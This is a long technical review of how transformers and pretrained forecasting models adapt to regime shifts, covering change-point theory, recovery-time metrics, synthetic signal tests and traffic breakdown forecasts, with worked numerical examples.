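forecast = sum over k of P(change after pair k, given the data) × forecast from the pairs after k

This is Bayesian model averaging, as in Adams and MacKay's method, except that it assumes exactly one change.

### Running sums and subtraction

Dudley and colleagues set out to prove that a transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired, by constructing one layer by layer. An example with a single input shows how it works. The first three pairs follow the rule y = 3x and the last two follow y = −x, with no noise:

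| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 3 | 6 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Running sum of x² | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Running sum of x × y | 3 | 15 | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| Running sum of y² | 9 | 45 | 54 | 55 | 59 |

The first layer computes the running sums. An attention head that gives every earlier pair the same weight outputs their average, and multiplying that average by the number of pairs gives the sum. The network therefore needs information about each pair's position.

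The second layer has one attention head for each candidate change point. Each head retrieves the sums up to its candidate, and the network subtracts them from the latest sums. For a change after pair 3, this leaves 11 − 6 = 5 for x² and 13 − 18 = −5 for x × y. Dividing the second by the first gives −1, the slope of the new rule. Least squares on all five pairs would give a slope of about 1.2, which fits neither rule.

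The remaining two layers use these sums to calculate each candidate's forecast and probability, then the weighted average of the forecasts. They need no attention heads, because all the sums are now in one place. Four layers are enough for any number of candidates, but more candidates require more heads. If the change can come after any of 11 pairs, the second layer needs 12 heads, including one for the latest sums. If the network receives the exact change point, one head is enough.

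The sums of y² measure how well each candidate's rule fits, but the published formula for the probabilities wrongly scores only the pairs after the candidate change point. The terms for earlier pairs do not cancel out, contrary to the published justification, because each candidate assigns different pairs to the old rule. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, slopes have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 10, and the change is equally likely after pair 2, 3 or 4. The full calculation gives a 99.7% probability to a change after pair 3. The published formula gives 74% to a change after pair 4 because it leaves out how badly pair 4 fits the old rule. The formula is simple to correct because the second layer has already retrieved the sums needed to score the earlier pairs.

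Even with the repair, the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist. Dudley and colleagues leave open whether training must find them. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for ordinary regression. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether training finds a good solution.

### Four levels of information

In the regression experiment, each sequence had 30 pairs. In training, the rule changed after a pair drawn at random from pairs 10 to 20. In testing, it always changed after pair 12, so the change point was pair 13. Dudley and colleagues chose a position away from the middle of the training range so that a network could not do well just by acting as if the rule always changed in the middle. They averaged the squared error at each step over 5,000 test sequences.

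They varied what the network received about the change through the positional encoding, the numbers that mark each pair's place in the sequence.

| Information about the change | Error before the change | Error at the first new pair | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position, from the start | Lowest | About the same as with no data | Falls as new pairs arrive |
| Exact position, only after the change | Higher | Almost ten times as large | Matches the row above after one step |
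| Only the range of possible positions | Higher | Almost ten times as large | Takes several more pairs to recover |
| None | Higher | Almost ten times as large | Much like the row above |

The errors before the change differ because a network that isn't given the exact position of the change has to allow for both rules in its forecast. If pairs 11 and 12 clearly followed the old rule, there is a one-in-nine chance that pair 13 will be the first under the new one. The new rule is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average forecast is 0, and the best overall forecast is eight ninths of the old rule's forecast. A network given the position can use the old rule's full forecast until the change.

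At the change, even a network given its exact position has no information about the new rule. Its advantage is that it can stop using the old one. The other networks' errors are puzzlingly large, however. If the two rules are independent draws centred on zero, as the theory assumes, applying the old rule should give only twice the expected squared error of forecasting 0. The almost tenfold increase suggests that the rules in the experiment differed by more than this, or that the errors were compared with something other than the error of forecasting 0.

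The last two rows are similar because the network without information could learn the range from its training data, where the rule always changed after one of pairs 10 to 20. It was therefore never tested without any indication of when the rule might change.

Dudley and colleagues compared the networks with the best forecaster for each level of information. The network given the exact position of the change closely matched an oracle baseline that fits ridge regression (least squares with the coefficients pulled towards zero) only to pairs from the current regime. The network given only the range of possible positions closely tracked Bayesian model averaging. They compared plotted error curves and gave no numerical measure of the remaining gap.

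A second experiment used linear dynamical systems. The state is a list of numbers, and each new state is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. The matrix changed once in each sequence of 40 states, after a randomly chosen state from 15 to 25 in training and after state 17 in testing. Learning the new matrix takes several observations. If the state has five numbers, the matrix has 25 unknown entries and each step supplies five equations, so even without noise it takes five steps to determine them.

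The results were similar. Every network's error rose at the change, but it rose least for the network given the exact position of the change from the start. A network given the position afterwards caught up as soon as it received it, while the network never given the position needed several more steps. The network with the exact position again matched the oracle baseline, and the network without it closely tracked an average over possible change points.

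### Always exactly one change

These matches are good evidence that training can produce a near-optimal forecaster for sequences like those in training. The test change point was inside the training range, though, and every training sequence contained exactly one change.

Some of the recovery could therefore happen without the transformer detecting the change, as with the coins that switched every 20 flips. Given only the training schedule, pair 13 has a 27% chance of following the new rule, pair 16 has a 55% chance, and pair 21 is certain to follow it. The match with Bayesian model averaging in the first few steps after the change is better evidence of detection than the low error near the end.

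A sequence with no change would be a revealing test, because the ideal forecaster for this training distribution would abandon a correct rule at pair 21. All its hypotheses place the change at or before that pair. None includes a second change, so if the rule changed again at pair 25, the forecaster would keep fitting one rule to all the pairs since the first change.

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences containing up to 25 linear systems, with labels marking every switch. Early in training, the networks forecast the third system in a sequence much worse than the first, because the earlier systems interfered. This improved after about two million training examples. At the end of training, errors six to eight steps into a new system still rose slowly with the number of earlier systems, although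 every switch was labeled.

A network that matches least squares in training may also fail when the rules differ from those it was trained on. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on noiseless linear rules with coefficients between −1 and 1. The average squared error was 0.000009 in that range, 0.04 with coefficients between −2 and 2, and 0.62 with coefficients between −3 and 3. Least squares was exact in all three ranges. A network that handles smaller regime shifts almost perfectly could therefore fail after a shift to a much steeper rule.

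More varied training can help. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on rules within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was about 120 degrees or more, the networks forecast well for rules in every direction. The Bayesian forecaster for the same training distribution could not do this, because it gives no probability to rules outside the training range. Like some of the coin networks, these networks did better on unfamiliar data because they did not match the optimal forecaster exactly.

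### When old data remain useful

In one variant of the regression experiment, the new rule was nearly the negative of the old one. If the old slope was 3, the new slope would be close to −3. A forecaster that discarded the old data would therefore lose most of the information it needs.

The baseline for this variant estimates the old rule, reverses its sign and uses the result as the prior for the new one. If the true new slope is −3.1 and the next input is 1, the reversed rule forecasts −3, with a squared error of 0.01. Starting from scratch forecasts 0, with a squared error of 9.6, and continuing with the old rule forecasts 3, with a squared error of 37. The prior's variance is the variance of the old estimate plus the variance of the small random difference between the reversed rule and the new one. The baseline corrects any remaining error as new pairs arrive.

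The transformer given the exact change point closely matched this baseline. It must have learned the reversal from its training sequences, because nothing in a single sequence reveals the reversal before the change. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the two rules are independent.

Old data can help even without such a neat relationship. Pesaran and Timmermann's *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006) shows that including data from before the break makes the forecast more biased but can make it less variable. Suppose a series' mean shifts by half a standard deviation of the noise, and four observations have arrived since. If we estimate the new mean by averaging those four, the expected squared error is 0.25 times the noise variance. Adding the last four old observations reduces this to 0.19 times. If the shift is ten standard deviations,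 adding even one old observation raises the error to 4.2 times the noise variance.

Old data are more useful when the shift is small, when few new observations are available, and when the noise increases at the shift. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that the date of a shift may be clear soon after it happens, while its size is still hard to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann find that knowing the date can improve forecasts even when the size is uncertain.

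When a rule drifts gradually, fading out old data usually works best. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) analyses a form of attention that multiplies its running sums by a learned factor between 0 and 1 at each step, much like exponential smoothing. On drifting rules, it had lower errors than the same attention without fading. Unlike subtraction, a single fading factor cannot cut off the data at an abrupt change. *Gating is Weighting* (2025) studies a more flexible version, with factors that can vary from step to step and so give different weights to different parts of the input.

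An old regime may also return. In the experiment by Daniels and colleagues, a label could indicate the return of an earlier system. The networks learned to use the label for the first forecast only late in training, after roughly 15 to 25 million examples. When the researchers substituted the label of a different earlier system, the first forecast got much worse but later ones hardly changed. After one observation, the networks apparently identified the system from the data rather than from the label.

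### Announced dates as inputs

Governments often announce policy changes in advance. Dudley and colleagues tested whether giving a pretrained model the date of such a change improves its forecasts without retraining. They used TabPFN, a model for tables of data, and gave it one row for each time step.

The first test used disease data from Thailand for 1980 to 2021, divided into 30-step episodes around known policy changes. For each forecast, the model received the other episodes as examples and the observed part of the target episode. Each row contained the time step, the standardised disease count, and whether the policy was expected to raise or lower the count. In two of the three versions, the rows also included the distance to the policy change, either as a plain number or encoded as sine and cosine waves.

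The model forecast three steps ahead from each origin. With the distance included, the average absolute error was about 25% lower at the most affected origins, which came shortly before the change, when the forecast extended into the new regime. The advantage shrank after the change, as new data revealed the shift. The distance therefore mainly helped the model anticipate the change, and helped less with relearning afterwards.

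All three versions received the direction of the shift, so the 25% measures how much timing helps when the direction is already known. In practice, the direction may be harder to predict than the timing. The change also came between steps 10 and 20 in every example episode, so even the version without dates had some information about when to forecast one. Dudley and colleagues do not specify whether they standardised each series using only past values. If they used the whole episode, the inputs would have contained some information about the new level.

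In the second test, the model forecast the next day's federal funds rate, the main US short-term interest rate, and the next day's S&P 500 share index. All three versions of the model received recent values and simple statistics based on them. Two also received the number of business days to or from the nearest Federal Reserve policy statement, but none received the direction or size of any policy change. For both series, the version with the plain number of days had the lowest average error, and the version without dates had the highest.

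This is weaker evidence about regime shifts, because Dudley and colleagues report only the average error over all days. The gain could have come from days far from any announcement. The paper describes the test as volatility forecasting, but the model predicted the level of each series. Knowing an announcement's date could improve forecasts of volatility without helping to predict whether prices will rise or fall. The Federal Reserve sometimes makes unscheduled announcements, as in March 2020. If the dates included those, the distance to the nearest announcement would have given the model information that no forecaster had at the time.

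Pretrained models often benefit from inputs whose future values are known. *t0* (2026), which describes one pretrained model, reports that these inputs raised the model's skill score by 6.3 points on benchmark tasks that had them. Inputs with only past values raised it by 2.7 points on tasks that had only those. These averages are weak evidence of how much the inputs help with events whose effects the model has not seen.

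In *CovNovBench*, Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained models, including Chronos-2 and a version of TabPFN, on series where the planned future policy or treatment was new. The models received the full plan, including its timing and content. Errors were higher than with familiar plans in 52 of 54 comparisons. For simulated cancer patients who had never had treatment, errors were roughly 24 to 57 times as high when treatment began.

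*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. When a future event repeated a past one, the models improved on the last-value forecast by 48% to 85%. When the event moved the inputs beyond their past range, the models did between 7% worse and 50% better than that forecast. Giving the models examples of more past events helped, especially with events of the second kind.

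Pan and colleagues suggest supplying examples from other series in which the new treatment has already occurred. The Thai test similarly included other episodes of policy change, which gave the model evidence about what tends to happen after the announced date.

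## Counting the observations a forecaster needs to recover

In *Timesynth* (2026), Haque, Elhabian and Pettine found that neural networks vary widely in how many new observations they need to recover from an unannounced change. They changed the rhythm of artificial heart, pulse and brain signals and had 11 kinds of network forecast each signal at set distances from the change.

To make the signals realistic, they fitted wave formulas to real recordings and generated new waves with similar settings, at ten values per second for 300 seconds. In the change test, each signal switches once between a slow and a fast rhythm, typically from 0.85 to 1.15 cycles per second, like a heart rate rising from 51 to 69 beats per minute. The new rhythm starts at the point in the cycle where the old one stopped, so no large jump marks the change, although the wave's height also changes slightly.

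Each network received 50 values and forecast the next 100. Each had trained on 600 signals with changes of this kind, so the experiment measures adaptation to a familiar type of change rather than off-distribution performance.

| Network | How it processes the window | New observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Attention between overlapping patches of 15 values | 6 |
| ModernTCN | Convolutions, which combine neighbouring values | 6 |
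| FreMLP | Converts the whole window into frequencies | about 15 |
| NBeats | Stacked layers that each see the whole window | about 15 |
| Transformer | Attention between individual values | about 40 |

PatchTST needed 0.6 seconds to recover, and the plain Transformer needed about 4. The observation counts are approximate because Haque and colleagues tested only nine distances between the change and the forecast origin. These included 30 and 40 observations, so the Transformer may have recovered anywhere between the two. When the change came after the forecast origin, every network predicted the old rhythm.

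### Measuring error in degrees

The counts in the table depend on phase, the position of a wave within its cycle, expressed as an angle. A peak and the next trough are 180 degrees apart. Haque and colleagues calculate the phase of the forecast and of the true signal at each step, take the absolute difference, and average it over the 100 forecast steps. They leave out steps where the true wave is very small, because phase is unreliable there. A forecast with random timing would have an average difference of 90 degrees.

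A network that misses the change and continues at 0.85 cycles per second while the signal runs at 1.15 falls behind by 10.8 degrees per step. It is half a cycle out after 17 steps, and its average error over all 100 steps is 90 degrees. To average 20 degrees of error, a forecast that starts in phase must get the frequency right to within about 0.011 cycles per second. Six observations cover only two thirds of a cycle at the new frequency, so PatchTST and ModernTCN did surprisingly well. The test signals had no added noise, so real recordings would probably require more observations.

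Average error in the signal's own units would have hidden some of these differences. A forecast wave with the correct amplitude but 60 degrees out of phase has the same average absolute error as a flat line through the middle of the signal, and beyond 60 degrees the flat line has the lower error. A network that cannot predict the timing accurately can therefore reduce its average error by flattening its forecast. On signals without a change, Haque and colleagues found groups of networks with similar absolute errors whose phase errors differed by up to 53 degrees.

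Phase has the opposite weakness, since a forecast wave can have perfect timing and the wrong height. One version of MICN, another convolutional network, tracked the new frequency accurately after ten observations but forecast the wave's height worse than a simple linear model. Its height forecasts were also worse when there was no change in the window or the forecast period, so a slow reaction cannot explain the error.

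*Timesynth* also gives two versions of the recovery criterion. In the main text, a network recovers when its phase error is within 20 degrees of its own error on signals without a change. In the appendix, its median phase error must fall below 20 degrees. The difference is small for a network whose usual error is 5 degrees, but a network whose usual error is 50 degrees could count as recovered at 70 degrees under the first version and might never recover under the second. Several linear models had phase errors above 50 degrees even on clean signals.

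### Why some networks adapted faster

Haque and colleagues attribute the ranking to local processing. Six new observations are only 12% of a 50-step window but can make up 40% of a 15-step patch. A network that first combines neighbouring values can detect the new rhythm within that patch, while full attention, in their account, spreads the evidence across the whole window.

The results only partly support this. MICN also processes local stretches, yet both its versions scored below the plain Transformer in the change test when Haque and colleagues combined phase, frequency and height. FreMLP and NBeats, which process the whole window at once, scored above the Transformer. Haque and colleagues accept that local processing is not enough on its own. The networks also differ in depth and many other details, so a better test would vary patch length within a single architecture.

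The advantage of patches may also be specific to rhythms. A network has to compare several neighbouring values to detect a frequency, with or without patches. But it can detect a jump from 0 to 10 from a single value, so patches may slow its reaction to that kind of change.

### Signals that keep switching

In a harder test, the signal had a fixed probability, between 0.1 and 0.9, of switching rhythm at each step. Haque and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers unobserved states from data, to estimate whether the forecasts switched about as often as the true signal. They set a limit on how far the two patterns of switching could differ.

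PatchTST met the limit at two of the five probabilities, 0.7 and 0.9. Six other networks met it at one probability and five at none, counting the two versions of MICN separately. NBeats was one of the five networks that never met it, although it had adapted fairly quickly to a single change. No network met the limit at 0.1 or 0.3.

The networks may have learned something about the switching despite these failures. They were all trained on squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible futures. Those futures switch at different times, so their average is a blurred wave that does not switch the way any one of them does. Even an ideal forecaster of the mean could therefore fail this test. Haque and colleagues suggest using models that forecast probabilities or track hidden states.

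The successes are also hard to interpret. The method estimates frequency from windows of 16 values. At a switching probability of 0.9, the signal changes state 13 or 14 times in each window, so the estimate can reflect little more than the average rhythm. This may be why two plain linear models also succeeded at 0.9.

### The first good forecast after a change

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want recovery speed to become the main measure of how well forecasting models adapt. They argue that series from different fields follow incompatible rules, so a universal pretrained model cannot know in advance how each will change. Their proposed measure is

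Time-to-Recovery = smallest k ≥ 1 for which E(c + k) ≤ baseline

where c is the change point, E is the error at a single step, and the baseline is the model's average error over a stable period before the change. For one-step-ahead forecasts, k is the number of new observations the model has seen. Haug and colleagues (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, had already defined a similar restoration time, the first step at which a model regains its average performance from before the change.

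Time-to-Recovery is easy to understand, but it lets a single lucky forecast count as recovery. Suppose a model's errors before the change are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean absolute error, 0.80, becomes the baseline. The series then shifts up by 2 and the model never adapts, so its errors now centre on 2. Each error still has a 0.11 probability of falling between −0.80 and 0.80, so the model counts as recovered after about nine steps on average.

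| Size of shift, in error standard deviations | Chance per step that a frozen model meets the criterion | Average Time-to-Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 73 |

After a shift of two standard deviations, 91% of frozen models would appear to recover within 20 steps. The first row also applies to a perfect forecaster that knows the new mean immediately. It takes 1.7 steps on average to count as recovered, because only 58% of its errors are smaller than its average error. The criterion works well for very large shifts, such as the jump from 0 to 10, where a frozen model has almost no chance of making a small error by luck.

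More noise distorts the results further. If the standard deviation of the noise triples at the change, a forecaster that knows the new mean needs 4.8 steps on average to recover. A frozen model that is wrong by 2 needs 5.9, down from 8.9 when the noise stayed the same, because the extra noise makes more of its forecasts close by chance. Averaging the errors would remove this effect, but even a perfect forecaster's average error would stay above the old baseline.

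A less noisy regime causes the opposite mistake. If the standard deviation falls from 3 to 1 while the mean shifts by 2, the frozen model's average error falls from 2.4 to 2.0. The model therefore counts as recovered from the start, although a forecaster that knew the new mean would have an average error of 0.8.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a volatile model may recover by chance. They propose a second measure, Intervention Recall, which is the share of real changes that a model signals within a set number of steps. This measure separates detection from adaptation, but a model that signals a change at every step would get a perfect score. It also requires an explicit signal, which most forecasting models do not produce.

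### Lining up the errors

Averaging over many series removes most of the luck. The tester lines the series up at their change points and averages the errors that follow the same number of new observations:

L(k) = average error, over all series, of forecasts made after k observations from the new regime

With 100 series, the frozen model's average absolute error after a shift of two standard deviations is 2.0, with a standard error of about 0.1, so it is easily distinguished from a recovered model's 0.8. Shaker and Hüllermeier similarly recommend repeating the experiment many times and averaging the resulting curves.

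Aligning the errors at the change matters because averaging them by calendar date can hide the peak. If the changes in 100 series fall on 100 different dates, and each causes one error of 10, the average error rises by only 0.1 on each date. Averaging the same errors by time since the change gives a peak of 10.

Simulations in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) show that a full-sample average can hide poor performance after a break. The method tested combines several forecasts and corrects the result using the persistence of past errors. In one simulation, this persistence fell sharply halfway through, and one version of the correction reduced squared error by 27% over the whole sample but increased it by 11% after the break. In every scenario, the corrections did worse in the first 12 periods after the break than in later periods.

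A 12-step-ahead forecast for the fifth step after a change point was made before the change, so its error does not show how quickly the model reacts. If a tester applied Time-to-Recovery to such forecasts, the first 11 steps would pass before any forecast had used a new observation. The tester should therefore count observations up to the forecast origin and draw a separate curve for each horizon.

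An average curve can still mislead if the series recover at different speeds. When half recover after two observations and half after 30, the average error falls in two stages, a pattern that no single series follows. Plotting the middle and upper range of the errors alongside the average would show the two groups.

Aligned curves can also be used to evaluate prediction intervals. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) evaluates intervals at the 10th and 50th forecasts after a break. One method restarts its calculations at every announced break. After a large simulated break, it had the smallest reliability gap at the 50th forecast, 0.035 compared with 0.052 for the best of five alternatives. After US Federal Reserve decisions, it did worse than all five, possibly because many decisions change little and restarting after them discards useful data.

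### Reaction, recovery and total excess error

Reaction time concerns the forecast itself. With a copy of each series that has the same noise but no shift, as in *SynForecast*, the tester can isolate the response:

progress after k observations = (forecast with the shift − forecast without it) / size of the shift

Reaction time is the smallest k at which average progress reaches the chosen fraction, such as one half.

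Recovery time requires a reference curve, R(k), and a margin:

recovery time = smallest k for which L(j) ≤ R(j) + margin at every j from k to K

K is the last step of the test. With a limited number of series, random variation can still push a recovered curve over the margin, so the tester should set the margin above the standard error or smooth the curve first.

One possible reference is the error of an oracle baseline that knows the new mean. This error rises and falls with the noise, so the reference adjusts to noisier and quieter regimes. But a forecaster's error may never come close to it. With a weight of 0.5, exponential smoothing has an extra squared error of a third of the noise variance, however long the new regime lasts. With a margin of 0.2, it would never count as recovered from any change, and it would fail the same test on a series that had never changed.

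Shaker and Hüllermeier avoid this because their reference is the same learner, trained only on the new regime. They also run the learner on a stream that stays in the old regime and on a mixed stream that moves from the old regime to the new one. Recovery begins when performance on the mixed stream falls below 95% of performance on the old regime, and ends when it reaches 95% of performance on the new one. They record the largest loss between those two points.

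Their method needs two changes for forecasting. They shuffle real data to make the two unchanging streams stationary, but shuffling a time series would destroy the order a forecaster relies on, so a tester needs a simulator or two long stretches of data without a regime shift. They also divide the recovery period by the length of the stream, so a recovery that takes 500 observations scores 0.5 in a stream of 1,000 and 0.05 in one of 10,000. The number of observations is more useful for comparing results between tests.

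Chang (2026), in *Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derives a bound that shows why the reference should come from the new regime. The bound applies to a recurrent network's internal state, not its forecasts. After a change, the average distance from the state to its new mean is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks by a constant factor with each observation. The second is the normal spread of the state in the new regime, which does not shrink. If the factor is 0.8 and the shift is ten times this spread, the first term falls to the size of the spread after about ten observations.

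Total excess error adds up the whole cost of a slow reaction:

total excess error = sum of L(k) − R(k) for k from 1 to K

The sum starts at k = 1 because the forecast for the change point is made before there is any evidence of the change. The next table applies these measures to a shift of two standard deviations with the noise unchanged. The recovery times use each rule's own long-run squared error in the new regime as the reference, with a margin of 0.2, and the excess errors use the oracle baseline. The margin and the excess errors are in units of the noise variance. The last column gives the chance that, at any one step in a series without a change, noise alone moves the forecast at least halfway to where the new level would have been.

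| Rule | Reaction time (half the shift) | Recovery time | Excess error, 10 steps | Excess error, 50 steps | False reaction per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the old mean | never | never | 40 | 200 | 0% |
| Smoothing, a = 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 8.1 | 12.7 | 0.1% |
| Smoothing, a = 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 4.2% |
| Last value | 1 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 16% |

The best rule depends on the length of the test. Smoothing at 0.5 has the lowest excess error over ten steps, but smoothing at 0.2 overtakes it after 26 steps because its forecasts are less noisy once it has adapted. A total therefore means little unless the tester also states K. Although the last-value rule recovers first by its own standard, its excess error over 50 steps is four times that of smoothing at 0.2.

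The frozen rule is a useful second reference because it shows how much a forecaster could gain by adapting. Over 50 steps, smoothing at 0.2 removes 94% of the frozen rule's excess error. If the shift were only half a standard deviation, the frozen rule's total excess error would be 12.5 and the last-value rule's would still be 50, so not reacting would be better than using the last value. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) compares data-stream classifiers with both a learner that never adapts and one that knows the correct state after a fixed delay. These two reference learners performed almost equally well on some datasets, so those datasets were not very useful for testing adaptation.

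### Runs that never recover

Some forecasters will not recover before the test ends. Leaving out these failures makes a model look faster than it is, and the effect grows with the number of failures. Suppose a model is tested on ten series. It recovers after five observations in six of them and does not recover within 200 observations in the other four. The average recovery time in the six successful runs is 5. Counting each failure as 200 raises the average to 83, but that number depends mostly on when the tester stopped. It is clearer to report that the model recovered in 60% of the series and that its median recovery time was five observations.

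A second change may also cut a run short before recovery. The standard approach in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, is to count each interrupted series as unrecovered for as long as the tester can observe it, then drop it from the calculation. This gives a curve of the estimated share that has recovered after each number of observations.

A failure to recover may just mean that the test was too short. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's experiments, two tree-based learners never recovered on a medical dataset of 683 cases, but one of them recovered quickly on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. The direction of the change can also matter. Another learner recovered when a simulated problem was replaced by an easier one but not when the order was reversed, so a test should include changes in both directions.

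Recovery time can also exaggerate small differences near the threshold. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Cha, 2025) tests a method that infers changing priorities from observed decisions, such as how a power network divides its output. In the power simulation, doubling the size of a shock raised the recovery time from 0 to more than 200 steps, the full length of the test, but raised the accumulated error after the shock by only 23%. The smaller shock also increased the error, but never enough to cross the threshold, so its recovery time was 0.

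### Reacting when nothing has changed

The limits on detection delay imply that a forecaster that reacts faster to changes will generally also react more often when nothing has changed, so the test also needs series without a change. The tester picks an arbitrary step in each of these series as a pretend change point, then counts how often the forecast moves at least halfway to where the new level would have been.

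A low false-reaction rate per step can be misleading because the chance of a false reaction grows over several steps. In the table, the last-value rule has a 16% chance of a false reaction at any one step, but an 82% chance of at least one over ten steps. Smoothing at 0.5 reacts faster than smoothing at 0.2, but is about 30 times as likely to react falsely at any given step. Reaction times are therefore easiest to compare between forecasters with similar false-reaction rates. If a model has an adjustable setting, the tester can choose the value that gives the desired rate on unchanged series before measuring reaction times.

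## Traffic speeds that switch between free flow and congestion

On a real road nobody sets the change points, so a tester has to find them in the recorded speeds. At a bottleneck, heavy traffic can switch suddenly from free flow to congestion, which traffic engineers call a breakdown. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016) describes a sharp fall in speed during a breakdown, although as many cars per hour may still get through. According to the paper, breakdowns become more likely as flow increases.

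*Probabilistic Description of Traffic Breakdowns* shows one way to label these events. At two bottlenecks on Toronto's Highway 401, a gap separated the speeds of free and congested traffic. The researchers set a threshold in the middle of the gap, at 90 km/h, and counted a breakdown when the average speed across all lanes stayed below it for at least five minutes. The five-minute rule excludes brief dips, but it also delays the label until five minutes after the speed falls below the threshold.

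Wang and colleagues tested three pretrained models on two public datasets of traffic speeds recorded every five minutes, METR-LA from Los Angeles and PEMS-BAY from the San Francisco Bay Area. They reported results separately for different traffic regimes, including the transitions between free flow and congestion. Errors were up to 11 mph in transitions, compared with about 3 mph overall. The 90% prediction intervals also covered as few as 55% of outcomes in transitions. Overall averages hid both problems because most of the data came from free-flowing traffic.

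Most tests would not show how a model handles the switch between free flow and congestion. In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) found that Chronos-2's 80% intervals covered 71% of outcomes in METR-LA and 78% in PEMS-BAY, but they did not report coverage separately for each regime. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, says that public benchmarks rarely report how models handle regime changes. Pretrained models may also have been trained on public datasets like these.

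### Two likely speeds and nothing between them

Suppose traffic is moving at 60 mph and has an even chance of slowing to 20 mph in a breakdown before the target time. The forecast distribution should have one peak near 60 mph and another near 20 mph. Every forecast between those two speeds has the same average absolute error of 20 mph, so a median forecast can be 40 mph, even though the traffic never moves at that speed.

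If a breakdown has less than a 50% chance of happening, the best median forecast stays at 60 mph, and its average absolute error is 40 mph times the chance of a breakdown. At a 27.5% chance, the error is 11 mph, the same as the largest transition error in the traffic study. An ideal forecaster facing that risk could do no better, so an 11 mph error does not by itself show that a model's forecasts were poor.

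The full forecast distribution is more informative, but some methods blur its two peaks. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) tests several methods on simulated series in which an extreme value may persist or collapse towards normal. In forecasts two steps ahead, a neural network that builds its forecast from several overlapping curves clearly separated the two possibilities. Another method, FlexZBoost, put most of the probability near the current value and did not clearly show the possible collapse.

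The choice of quantiles can also hide a peak. A 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, but Chronos-Bolt outputs only the quantiles from 10% to 90%. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that extrapolating beyond the quantiles used in training is unreliable. If the chance of a breakdown is 8%, the true 5% quantile is near 20 mph, while the 10% quantile and all those above it are near 60 mph. Extrapolating from those higher quantiles to the 5% quantile would miss the peak near 20 mph.

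### Adding historical speeds

Wang and colleagues compared the models with a simple baseline that draws its forecasts from the speeds each sensor recorded in the training data. The baseline's intervals covered more of the outcomes during transitions than those of any of the three models, but its overall accuracy was far worse. A sensor's history contains both free flow and congestion, so an interval based on it can span both. *t0* points out that a forecast that ignores the current context can be calibrated over all outcomes and still give no useful information about the next few hours.

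They then combined each model's forecast with the historical speeds. The mixture nearly matched the baseline's coverage during transitions and kept the pretrained model's accuracy. A calculation shows how both are possible. Suppose a model forecasts a mean speed of 62 mph with a standard deviation of 3 mph. Suppose also that 80% of the sensor's historical speeds come from free flow and follow that same distribution, while the other 20% come from congestion, with a mean of 25 mph and a standard deviation of 5 mph.

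| Weight on history | Probability of congestion | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 62.0 mph | 57 to 67 mph |
| 20% | 4% | 61.8 mph | 55 to 67 mph |
| 40% | 8% | 61.7 mph | 27 to 67 mph |

The lower end of the interval drops abruptly once the probability of congestion passes 5%, while the median hardly moves. The mixture therefore covers more breakdowns without losing much accuracy.

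However, a mixture with a fixed weight assigns a breakdown the same probability at three in the morning as in the evening rush. Its wider intervals cover more breakdowns, but it may be no better at identifying when one is likely. The interval from 27 to 67 mph also includes many speeds that are very unlikely under the forecast. Two separate ranges, one for each regime, would describe the forecast better.

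### Covering 90% of outcomes and none of the switches

If 5% of windows contain a switch, a model's 90% prediction intervals can miss the outcome in every one of them and still cover 90% of all outcomes, as long as they cover 94.7% of the outcomes in the other windows. Such intervals are useless to a driver who wants to avoid traffic jams.

But a perfect forecaster could produce the same result. Suppose every window has the same probability p of a breakdown, and nothing known at the forecast origin distinguishes one window from another. A 90% interval with equal tails leaves out the lowest 5% of possible speeds. If p is 5% or less, those include every breakdown. If p is larger, the interval covers this share of the breakdowns:

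1 − 0.05/p

The share is 50% when p is 10%, 55% when p is 11%, and 75% when p is 20%. The lowest coverage in the traffic study was also 55%. A forecaster that knew the exact probabilities would have the same low coverage when p is 11% if the tester looked only at windows in which a breakdown occurred.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. An honest forecaster who wants to look accurate then has to make less accurate forecasts. They demonstrate this by simulating outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knows the predictable part of each outcome, which accounts for a third of the variance. An "extremist" has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

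| Forecaster | Average absolute error, all outcomes | Average absolute error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect use of the information | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
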